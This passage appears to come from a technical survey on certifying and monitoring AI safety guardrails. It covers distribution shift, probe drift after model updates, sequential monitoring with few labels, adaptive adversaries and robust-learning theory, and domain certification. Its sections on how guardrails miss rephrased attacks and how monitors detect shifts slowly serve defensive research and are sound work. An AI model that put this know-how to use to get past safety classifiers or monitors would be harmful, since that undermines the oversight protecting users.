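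On real data the method was safe but rarely useful. Ariq and colleagues grouped records from Covertype, a dataset of forest types, into 8 or 32 kinds of input and tested adaptation to different areas. The certificate rejected every update. Adapting without it would have raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points in the planned tests, so the rejections prevented some harm, but they also prevented some small gains that a direct test with 10,000 deployed labels found. For image classifiers on corrupted photographs, the bound was vacuous and the experiment violated the theorem's assumptions. Ariq and colleagues present that experiment only as a demonstration of the method's limits.

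Comparing two classifiers is less sensitive to distribution change than certifying either alone, because the difference in their errors depends only on inputs that they label differently. Changes elsewhere don't matter. In one test, the two classifiers disagreed on a region containing 1% of deployed inputs. Concentrating the labels in that region reduced the average uncertainty about label frequencies there from ±58 percentage points to ±3, though finding the 2,000 inputs to label required about 200,000 unlabelled ones. A team that wants to replace one guardrail with another could likewise run both on deployed traffic and label a random sample of the cases on which they disagree.

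## How far do error rates move in practice, and can monitoring catch it?

Distribution shift can make a certificate badly wrong, but the theory doesn't show how much error rates change in practice. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by certifying a policy on one mixture of requests and then changing the mixture.

### A certified policy under changed traffic

Their policy is a selective predictor, which answers only when it is confident and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a human. In the shift experiment, a model sorted users' requests into known intents, such as a question about a bank balance. This is not a guardrail, but a guardrail that blocks content only when it is confident could use the same method. Priye and colleagues certify the policy in three steps:

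1. Using planning data, they fix a confidence score, a division of requests into $J$ groups, and a starting threshold for each group.
2. On a separate certification sample, they compute the exact binomial limit on the error rate among requests above the threshold, with failure probability $\delta/J$.
3. Like Kotte, they test thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, here a limit above 10%. Each step lowers the threshold, so the policy answers more requests. A group with no passing threshold gets no answers.

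With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy then has a precision of at least 90% in every certified group, where precision is the share of answered requests that it answers correctly.

Some requests fit none of the known intents, so any answer to them is wrong. These out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the ordinary evaluation data. When Priye and colleagues raised their share to 30% without changing the policy, its precision fell to 75.3%. Separate certificates for misses and false alarms would still hold under this label shift, but precision depends on the proportion of out-of-scope requests.

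Reweighting the certification sample by the true change in shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the policy then answered only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier that distinguished the two mixtures estimated the weights instead, the policy answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

A change in the correct answers was harder to repair. Priye and colleagues kept the requests the same but turned a fraction of the confident, correct outcomes into errors. Reweighting corrects for changes in the inputs, so it could not help. When they changed 5% of these outcomes, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the policy answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate. This is expected, because at most 90% of the formerly correct confident answers were still correct, which left no margin above the target.

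They also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. It detected a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 requests only 11.3% of the time. The small number of labels could explain this. Labelling 5% of 2,000 requests gives about 100 labels, and a 7% error rate measured on 100 cases has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, about the size of the change.

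Priye and colleagues chose the size of the shifts, so their experiment shows how each kind of shift affects a certificate but not how large the shifts are in deployment.

### Updating the monitored model

An update to the monitored model changes its activations, so an activation probe can receive inputs from a new distribution even if users send exactly the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates of public language models. They trained a linear probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new version. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, which gives 18 comparisons.

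The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, which mostly covered updates that turned a base model into an instruction-following one. In the second group, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

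The false alarm rate rose most when Mistral-7B v0.1 became an instruction-following model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the miss rate fell from 60.4% to 20.9%. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 nearly eliminated false alarms but raised the miss rate from 26.2% to 63.5%.

Monitoring AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, would have caught neither change. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, and it moved by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, and these updates mostly shifted or stretched the whole distribution. For example, if benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the ranking unchanged but puts about 15% of benign prompts above that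 threshold.

The false alarm rate is therefore easy to correct. Shire and Kim did so without new labels by running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. This brought the average false alarm rate to within 4% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. To get a certificate, a team could apply the threshold rule of Tong and colleagues to the new scores, provided the stored prompts are still a random sample of benign traffic.

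Resetting the threshold does not control misses. In the case where false alarms rose most, the miss rate after the reset was 64.9%, slightly worse than before the update. A team also needs stored harmful prompts to measure the miss rate.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers at every model update, after simulated drift of only 1–2% made embedding-based classifiers fail sharply. Shire and Kim's results suggest that changing the threshold is sometimes enough, but a team has to measure both error rates to know whether it is.

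### From curated prompts to real users

A threshold can also fail because the team calibrated it on unrepresentative prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors so that each flagged 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign user prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. The calibration sample was only 200 prompts, but they estimate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

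Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 it also cut average detection across 12 types of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection had therefore depended on a threshold that flagged too many benign prompts. Results also varied widely around the average. For one type of attack on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. When many attacks have nearly the same score, a small change in the threshold can determine whether the detector catches all or none of them.

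Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections of user prompts don't represent every deployment. But a similar failure occurred outside language-model guardrails in *CyberCane* (2026), where trained phishing filters calibrated to a 1% false alarm rate reached 20% to 23% on a newer collection of emails.

Shift can increase either kind of error. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input). On text about code, one detector lost most of its ability to catch attacks but raised few false alarms. Another still caught attacks in text about code but wrongly flagged more harmless legal text. Formatting alone could cause false alarms. A third detector flagged 72% of benign prompts wrapped in JSON, a common data format, and 92% of those that began with text resembling an authoritative instruction.

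### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their results informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
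|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

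The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of a prompt this long, so it hardly changes the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the harmful ones can still get too little weight among so many harmless tokens. The MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by using the highest-scoring tokens, but then any of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can trigger a false alarm. The rolling attention probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It did almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

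A certificate computed for the attention probe on short attacks would have been correct, but it would not have applied to long ones. Length may not explain the whole difference, because Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by inserting harmful requests into code, and these requests differed from those in the short test set.

Some shifts are less harmful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), training a probe on simulated tool responses instead of real ones lowered its score by only 0.012 on conversations in which the tools actually ran, and the 95% interval included zero. The score measures how well the probe ranks cases at low false alarm rates. Adding data from deployment and outside vendors to the training set raised the score on new cases from those sources by 0.138. But a ranking score can stay the same while the error rates at a fixed threshold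 change, as in Shire and Kim's experiments.

### Comparing benchmarks with different rules

Error rates often differ widely between benchmarks. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on material from eight domains, including finance, law and code generation. Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the models that Lamb and colleagues adapted and certified, missed 30% of unsafe cases in cybersecurity and 92% in code generation. Granite Guardian 3B missed 10% and 45%, respectively. Overall, the guardrails tended to miss unsafe cases more often than they wrongly flagged safe ones.

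We can't attribute these numbers to distribution shift alone. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from policy documents, had language models write examples that broke each rule, and then had the examples rewritten to comply. A guardrail trained on a different policy may be marked as missing an example that its own policy allows. The results also don't estimate error rates on ordinary traffic, because the generated examples are split roughly evenly between safe and unsafe, and the safe ones were deliberately kept close to the unsafe ones.

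Public benchmarks may also overstate accuracy on new prompts, because developers may have trained on those benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found accuracy up to 57 percentage points lower on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones, though the sample was small and the new prompts were also subtler.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) scored classifiers against one written policy to separate the effect of the rules from other errors. They added a clause that treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that had not been trained on such a rule had detection rates about 12 percentage points lower for violations of this clause than for violations of the others. A third classifier, which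 had been trained on the rule, caught 91% of the violations of this clause.

Sandoval and Topcu then trained small probes on each classifier's activations to estimate the probability that its verdict violated the policy, and reversed verdicts that were probably wrong. This brought the two classifiers' detection under the new clause to within 1.8 points of their detection under the older clauses. The activations therefore already contained the information needed to apply the new rule. The probes still had to learn from examples labelled by another language model, GPT-5-Nano, so its mistakes affect the measured agreement.

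### A sequential test for a live classifier

A team can also check whether the error rate has risen since certification. Recomputing an ordinary 95% confidence limit every day doesn't work, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solved this with an anytime confidence limit, which stays valid however often it is recomputed.

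Let $U$ be an upper limit on the original error rate, computed from the certification sample with failure probability $\delta_S$. As labels arrive from deployment, the team computes a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error rate over the first $t$ cases. With probability at least $1-\delta_T$, $L_t$ is a true lower limit for every $t$. The team chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and raises an alarm when

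$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

If the average error has never risen by more than $\varepsilon$, an alarm is possible only if $U$ or one of the $L_t$ is wrong. The probability of ever having a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$, however long the monitor runs. The test requires no assumption about the form of the shift, and it does not respond to shifts that don't affect the error. In an experiment with several distortions of handwritten digits, for instance, only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm.

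The test requires true labels for a representative sample of the traffic, although the labels may arrive late. If only flagged cases or user complaints get labels, the measured error may be a poor estimate of the true error.

A long good period can also delay detection, because the test tracks the average error rate since deployment began. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 15%, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The average exceeds 10% only after another 10,000 labelled cases, so detection would take that long even if the error rates were known exactly. Starting a new test at every time step avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee to an average of at least $1/\delta$ steps before a false alarm, which is only 20 steps for $\delta=0.05$. A team that checks once a day and wants an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms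 would need $\delta=0.001$, which makes each test slower to react.

### Monitoring with few labels

Labelling is the main burden of monitoring, especially for missed dangers. Even a single test at the 5% significance level needs 27 unsafe cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%. If 0.1% of traffic is unsafe, a random audit has to label about 27,000 cases to find that many. Labelling only flagged cases can't reduce this work, because misses are by definition unflagged. A better compromise is to sample unflagged cases with higher danger scores more often and weight each sampled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A few misses with very low scores can then dominate the estimate because their weights are so large, a common problem with importance weighting.

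Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels by having another model label most cases. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

$$(\text{error by model labels, unlabelled cases}) + (\text{true error} - \text{error by model labels, human-labelled cases}).$$

The second part corrects the labelling model's average bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model is poor, though a good model makes the estimate less variable.

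The time saved was modest in their test on a question-answering model, with one human label and 15 model labels per step. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method using the human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. The benefit may be smaller still for rare dangers if the labelling model misses the same cases as the safety classifier, because only the few human labels would then reveal the problem.

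Other methods use no human labels during monitoring. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guarantees of such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. The shift that the monitor is supposed to detect can itself violate those assumptions.

Sandoval and Topcu use unlabelled monitoring only to decide when to start a labelled audit. Their monitor counts how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict is low and raises an alarm if the count stays above normal. They tested it on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding harm categories that the probes had not seen in training. The monitor detected each of the ten categories in all ten of its runs, with the new material making up a median of 11.5% of traffic at detection. The test gives little evidence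 that the monitor would detect an attack as rare as the one in the earlier example, which made up 0.05% of traffic.

After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled new cases, updated the probes and tested them on separate data. In 79 of 100 episodes, this kept both missed violations and wrongly blocked content close to their earlier levels without exceeding the label budget. The other 21 episodes would have needed more labels or a retrained classifier.

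### When to recertify

A team knows about some changes in advance, such as a new model version or system prompt, so it can recertify the classifier before release instead of waiting for a monitor to raise an alarm.

The work needed to recertify a classifier after a model update depends on what the classifier reads. If a probe judges prompts alone, stored prompts keep their labels, and the team only needs to recompute the scores. A classifier that judges responses takes more work to recertify, because the new model gives new answers, and each needs a label. A new content policy can require relabelling in both cases.

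Recertification also becomes harder as the error rate approaches the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases each of 50 groups needs for an 80% chance of a certificate when the limit is 10% and the overall failure probability is 5%. Each group needs 450 cases if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. A moderate shift can therefore leave a classifier within its limit, but so close to it that proving this would take more cases than the team can reasonably collect.

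Repeated certificates need a stricter confidence level too. Certifying once, with 95% confidence, that a classifier misses at most 5% of unsafe cases takes 59 unsafe cases with no misses. If the classifier is recertified every week for a year, the union bound raises this to 136 unsafe cases a week to have 95% confidence that all 52 certificates are true. If 0.1% of traffic is unsafe, finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 136,000 cases every week. Even then, the certificate would not cover a new kind of attack that appeared the next day.

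## Do the guarantees hold when inputs are chosen to defeat the classifier?

A certificate can cover hostile inputs. As Lamb and colleagues point out, the i.i.d. assumption requires the certification sample and the deployed cases to be drawn independently from the same distribution, but it does not limit what those cases contain. A team can therefore certify a judge on jailbreak attempts, as Lamb and colleagues did with Egida, provided that later attempts come from the same source.

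*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives an example of such a fixed source. It tested a small classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, that sorts prompts into "safe" and 13 risk categories. The classifier was 78.5% accurate on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 59.1% accurate on 6,404 adversarial rewrites, which express the underlying request differently. The 40.9% error rate on the rewrites is poor, but it can be certified. If the rewrites are independent draws, the error on new rewrites from the same source is at most 42.4% with 95% confidence.

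An adaptive opponent chooses inputs after seeing how the deployed classifier responds. The distribution of inputs then depends on the classifier, so nobody can sample from it beforehand. Recertifying on the opponent's latest inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can respond to the new classifier too. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover adaptive adversaries, and presents its test against one as a diagnostic. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) note in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that stronger or adaptive attacks broke many earlier defences that lacked proofs.

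### What a 1% miss rate can hide

Suppose every harmful request has 1,000 possible phrasings. Judge A misses all phrasings of 1% of the requests and catches everything else. Judge B misses ten phrasings of every request. Both have a miss rate of 1% on a random phrasing of a random request, so no i.i.d. certificate for that rate can distinguish them.

Suppose an opponent wants an answer to one request and can keep rephrasing it. Judge A blocks every phrasing for 99% of requests, but Judge B misses at least one phrasing of every request. If the opponent tries phrasings in random order, finding one that Judge B misses takes about 91 attempts on average, and 300 attempts are enough 97% of the time. The opponent can then keep reusing that phrasing, which raises the miss rate on their traffic to 100%. The certificate still holds, but only for random phrasings.

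Limiting the number of attempts helps. If the operator suspends an account after five flagged requests, a random search from one account gets past Judge B only about 5% of the time. But the opponent may have many accounts, or may learn from each refusal and need fewer attempts.

A much lower miss rate also helps. But to certify a rate that keeps the chance of any miss in 10,000 independent random attempts below 5%, evaluators would need to test about 580,000 unsafe cases and find no misses.

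### Robust error

Theorists describe the opponent's options with a perturbation set $\mathcal U(x)$, which contains every input that the opponent could submit in place of $x$. The robust error of a classifier $h$ is the probability that at least one of these inputs fools it:

$$R_{\mathcal U}(h) = P\big(\text{some } z\in\mathcal U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label of $x$. If $\mathcal U(x)$ contains all phrasings of a request, the robust error on harmful requests is 1% for Judge A and 100% for Judge B.

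The earlier bounds for a fixed classifier also apply to robust error, because the original cases are still independent draws and each one either has a fooling perturbation or doesn't. Suppose a team proves for 900 of 1,000 held-out cases that no perturbation fools the classifier, and counts the other 100 as errors. The exact binomial bound then limits the robust error to 11.7%, whichever perturbations in $\mathcal U(x)$ the opponent chooses. A failed search for a fooling perturbation can't replace the proof, because a better search might still find one.

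### Adversarial VC dimension

Certifying a classifier on its training data requires a bound that holds for the whole hypothesis class. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) obtains one by replacing each classifier with a "corrupted" version. The corrupted version gives the original answer if every perturbation the opponent can make to the input gets the same label. Otherwise it outputs a special value that always counts as wrong, because the opponent can choose a perturbation that gets an incorrect label.

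The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled cases on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of errors. It replaces the ordinary VC dimension in the sample-size formula.

For linear classifiers, Cullina and colleagues proved that the two dimensions are equal if the opponent can move each input by at most a fixed distance. A linear probe on 4,096 activations still has dimension 4,097. The opponent may raise the lowest error that any probe can achieve, but the bound on how many examples it takes to get close to that error stays the same. (The opponent here changes the activations directly, which a user who only writes prompts cannot do.)

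For other classes, the adversarial dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension. One example is the class of classifiers that each flag exactly one point on a grid in the plane. Its VC dimension is 1, because no classifier flags two points. Suppose the opponent can move each coordinate by up to one step, and two safe cases sit at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. A classifier that flags $(0,0)$ is wrong about both, since the opponent can move either case there. One that flags $(0,1)$ is wrong about only the first, one that flags $(1,0)$ is wrong about only the second, and one that flags $(1,1)$ is wrong about neither. All four error patterns occur, so the adversarial dimension is at least 2. The same construction in $k$ dimensions gives an adversarial dimension of at least $k$.

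The adversarial VC dimension can also be smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. If an opponent can change some of a linear probe's input features without limit, any probe that relies on those features can be made to misclassify every example, so fewer patterns of errors are possible.

### When a vote is necessary

The usual approach to robust learning is to choose the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can fail even if the VC dimension is 1 and some classifier in the class has no robust errors at all. Every other "proper" method, meaning one that must return a classifier from the class, also fails in their example.

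The construction starts with $3m$ cases whose perturbation sets don't overlap, all with the same correct label. Each classifier labels all the original cases correctly but misclassifies some perturbations of $m$ of them. The deployed cases come from $2m$ of the $3m$, chosen so that one classifier is robust on all of them. A learner that sees only $m$ examples can't tell which of the remaining cases will be deployed, so it will often pick a classifier that misclassifies perturbations of those cases. With probability at least 1/7, the chosen classifier's robust error exceeds 1/8.

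No two classifiers in this construction fail on the same input, so a majority vote of any three is right everywhere, although the vote is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning, which may output a classifier outside the class, can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set. However, the number of examples their method needs could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

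Two papers removed the exponential in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains robust classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate with a vote over classifiers trained on all $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ training cases. If some classifier in the class has no robust errors, the number of examples needed is of order

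$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is the best possible rate even without an opponent.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof leaves out each case in turn. Let $q$ be the number of cases on which the vote fails when they are left out, and for each such case, choose a perturbation that fools the vote. Every classifier trained on a subset containing the case gets its perturbation right. Because the vote fails, at least half of the subsets without the case must produce classifiers that get its perturbation wrong. So at least one sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong about at least a fifth of the $q$ perturbations.

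The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the class to about $(eq/d)^d$ patterns of errors on these perturbations, which means many subsets must share a pattern. Subsets that share a pattern must all omit the same $q/5$ or more cases, so at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets can share one. Both bounds can hold only if $q\le 60d$. The robust error, averaged over samples, is therefore at most about $60d/m$. For a linear probe with ten inputs fixed in advance, $d$ is 11, so about 66,000 examples are enough to bring this average down to 1%.

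Training on every subset is impossible in practice, but a random selection is enough. The number of subsets needed depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles. This dimension is small for linear classifiers but can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. Montasser proved that some classes need this many rounds of robust training, no matter how many examples are available.

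Despite these results, the learned classifier may still have a high robust error if every classifier in the class does. Robust learning can also take more data for a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite an example with bell-shaped clusters in which ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples, but robust learning takes a number that grows roughly as the square root of the input dimension. For a language-model judge, the VC dimension is so large that the bound remains vacuous.

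### PAC-Bayes bounds for sampled perturbations

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the VC dimension, but they also replace the worst perturbation with random ones. For each case, they draw $n$ perturbations from a chosen distribution. The averaged risk is the probability that a single random perturbation fools the classifier, and the averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of the $n$ does. The three quantities are related by

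$$\text{averaged risk} \le \text{averaged-max risk} \le \text{robust error} \le \text{averaged risk} + \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between randomly perturbed cases and worst-case ones. A certificate for the averaged risk therefore limits the robust error only if random perturbations resemble the worst ones. If the opponent aims at weak spots that random sampling almost never finds, TV can be close to 100%.

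The bound on the averaged risk has the usual kl form, with the number of original cases in the denominator. Drawing more perturbations per case doesn't tighten the bound, because perturbations of the same case are not independent.

Viallard and colleagues tested the bounds on weighted votes of decision trees that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. They used about 7,000 images to build the trees and the prior, and 5,000 to compute the bounds. Without special training, the vote's error rose from 0.5% on clean images to 26.3% on perturbed images, with a certificate of 57.7%. Training on perturbed images reduced the error on them to 2.1% and the certificate to 6.5%. The certificate for the averaged-max risk, with 100 perturbations per image, was about 14%.

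However, the perturbations in these certificates targeted the prior's vote, so the certified attacker had not adapted to the final vote, which is the classifier a team would deploy. When Viallard and colleagues attacked the final vote directly, its error was 2.8%. This is below the certified bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would be.

### Why language has no natural perturbation set

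For images, a common perturbation set contains every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. Such changes are nearly invisible, so the correct label stays the same. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that text has no comparable neighbourhood. Deleting "never" from "never mix these two cleaners" turns a warning into dangerous advice, and a paraphrase can change every word of a request without changing its meaning.

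A set of small edits to a prompt would include texts with different correct labels and leave out most rewrites that keep its meaning. The right set would contain every text with the same meaning, but nobody can list them all, and deciding whether a text belongs can be as hard as judging whether it is harmful. A team could instead use a fixed program to produce 100 rewrites of each prompt and check them all, but the resulting certificate would cover only attackers who use those rewrites.

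Letting the classifier abstain can avoid the need to specify a perturbation set. Montasser points to PQ learning, a framework in which the learner receives labelled cases from one distribution and unlabelled test inputs from another, which may be arbitrary. The learner aims for a low error rate on the test inputs while rarely abstaining on inputs from the original distribution. If an opponent supplies the test inputs, the classifier may have to abstain on many of them, and a guardrail would then have to block these or send them to a human.

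### Verifying regions of a guardrail's representations

Kezins and colleagues define the opponent's options inside the classifier instead of in text. Their classifiers turn a prompt into a list of $k$ numbers, called its representation, and compute the score

$$f(x)=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

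They rotate the axes to fit a tighter box around the representations of known harmful prompts, then check whether the classifier flags every point in the box. Because $\sigma$ is increasing and each coordinate contributes separately to the sum, the score is lowest at the corner where $x_i$ takes its smallest allowed value if $w_i$ is positive and its largest if $w_i$ is negative. If the classifier flags this corner, it flags the whole box. Otherwise, the corner is a counterexample.

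For example, let the score be $\sigma(2x_1-x_2+0.5)$ and the threshold 0.5, so that the classifier flags points where the sum inside $\sigma$ is positive. In the box with $x_1$ between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, the worst corner is $(1,2)$, where the sum is 0.5, so the box passes. If $x_2$ can be as large as 3, the sum at the worst corner is −0.5, so the box fails. The check is exact and takes only about $k$ multiplications, even for a large model.

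Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They tried a single box and several smaller boxes around clusters. They also fitted bell curves to the representations and calculated the probability that a point drawn from the fitted distribution would be flagged. The table gives results at an ordinary threshold, which balances misses and false alarms, and at a cautious one, low enough to catch all 100 harmful test prompts.

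| Classifier | Harmful test prompts caught, ordinary threshold | Box certificates, either threshold | Bell-curve probability, ordinary threshold | Bell-curve probability, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | none | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | none | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | none | 80% | 80% |

At the cautious threshold, the smaller models flagged most of the benign test prompts. BERT flagged 59 of 100, and GPT-2 flagged 83. Llama's two thresholds are the same.

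The failed boxes are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. The worst corner combines the most extreme value of every coordinate, and there may be no real prompt that does this. If 4,096 coordinates were independent, normally distributed and equally weighted, the worst corner of a box around 10,000 points would score roughly 250 standard deviations below average. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing corner back into text, so nobody knows whether any prompt produces it.

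They argue that the failures are nevertheless real, because some of the harmful prompts used to build the regions had scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds. But any region that encloses a missed prompt is bound to fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts is enough to find those misses.

The bell-curve figures are averages over a fitted distribution, so they guarantee nothing against an opponent who picks the worst case. The fit also seems poor, because the gaps between predicted and actual detection rates are too large to be chance. BERT caught 86% of harmful test prompts when the fitted curves predicted 55%, and Llama caught all of them when the prediction was 80%.

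Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the classifier's last step, from representation to score, and not the transformer that maps each prompt to a representation. An opponent could still look for harmful prompts whose representations lie outside the box. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held out from its construction, and the smaller boxes together contained at most 28%. Kinds of harm missing from the construction set have no certificate.

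### Bounding off-topic output for every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives a guarantee that does hold for every possible prompt. It limits how likely a system is to produce a given off-topic response, such as tax advice from a health chatbot.

Their method, VALID, combines a general language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot manipulate it. For a prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

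1. $L$ generates a response $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. The system delivers the response if $\log_2\frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}\le kN$, where $k$ is a threshold set beforehand.
3. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

The probability of delivering $y$ is then at most

$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

for every prompt. The proof is short. $L$ generates $y$ with probability $L(y|x)$, and the system delivers it only if this probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Each attempt therefore delivers $y$ with at most that probability, and there are at most $T$ attempts. A prompt that makes $L$ very likely to write an off-topic response also makes the response fail the test.

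Suppose $k=3$ and $T=1$, and the guide gives the tokens of a 20-token off-topic response a geometric mean probability of 1 in 1,000. The limit is then $(8/1{,}000)^{20}$, or about $10^{-42}$. If the guide gives the tokens of a medical answer a geometric mean probability of 1 in 5, the limit exceeds 1, so it doesn't restrict that answer.

Emde and colleagues call a system domain-certified at level $\varepsilon$ if the limit is at most $\varepsilon$ for every forbidden response. They estimate that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year needs an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. That calculation covers only one forbidden response, so guaranteeing the same total across 1,000 of them would require an $\varepsilon$ 1,000 times smaller.

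The total probability of all forbidden responses is much harder to limit. For 20-token responses with $k=3$ and $T=1$, the limits add up to $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, times the probability that the guide generates a forbidden response of that length. This bound is below 1 only if the guide does so less than about once in $10^{18}$ samples, which no one could test. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is intractable, which is why they certify the worst single response.

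They can't list every forbidden response either, so they compute the certificate on a finite sample. With 1,000 independently drawn off-topic responses, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of responses from the same source have a higher limit than the highest in the sample, but an opponent might aim for those responses.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions, and report tight limits with little increase in refusals. However, an answer can stay on topic and still be unsafe. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guide trained from scratch on limited data may not distinguish good answers from false or misleading ones written in the same style.

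Their successor method, PRISM, starts from a pretrained guide, Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned it to favour medical answers over off-topic responses, using 20,000 of each. One version, PRISM-GA, directly raises the probability of medical text and lowers that of off-topic text. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that scores whole responses. Zhang and colleagues report that both versions rejected off-topic responses better than VALID and gave tighter limits across eight test settings.

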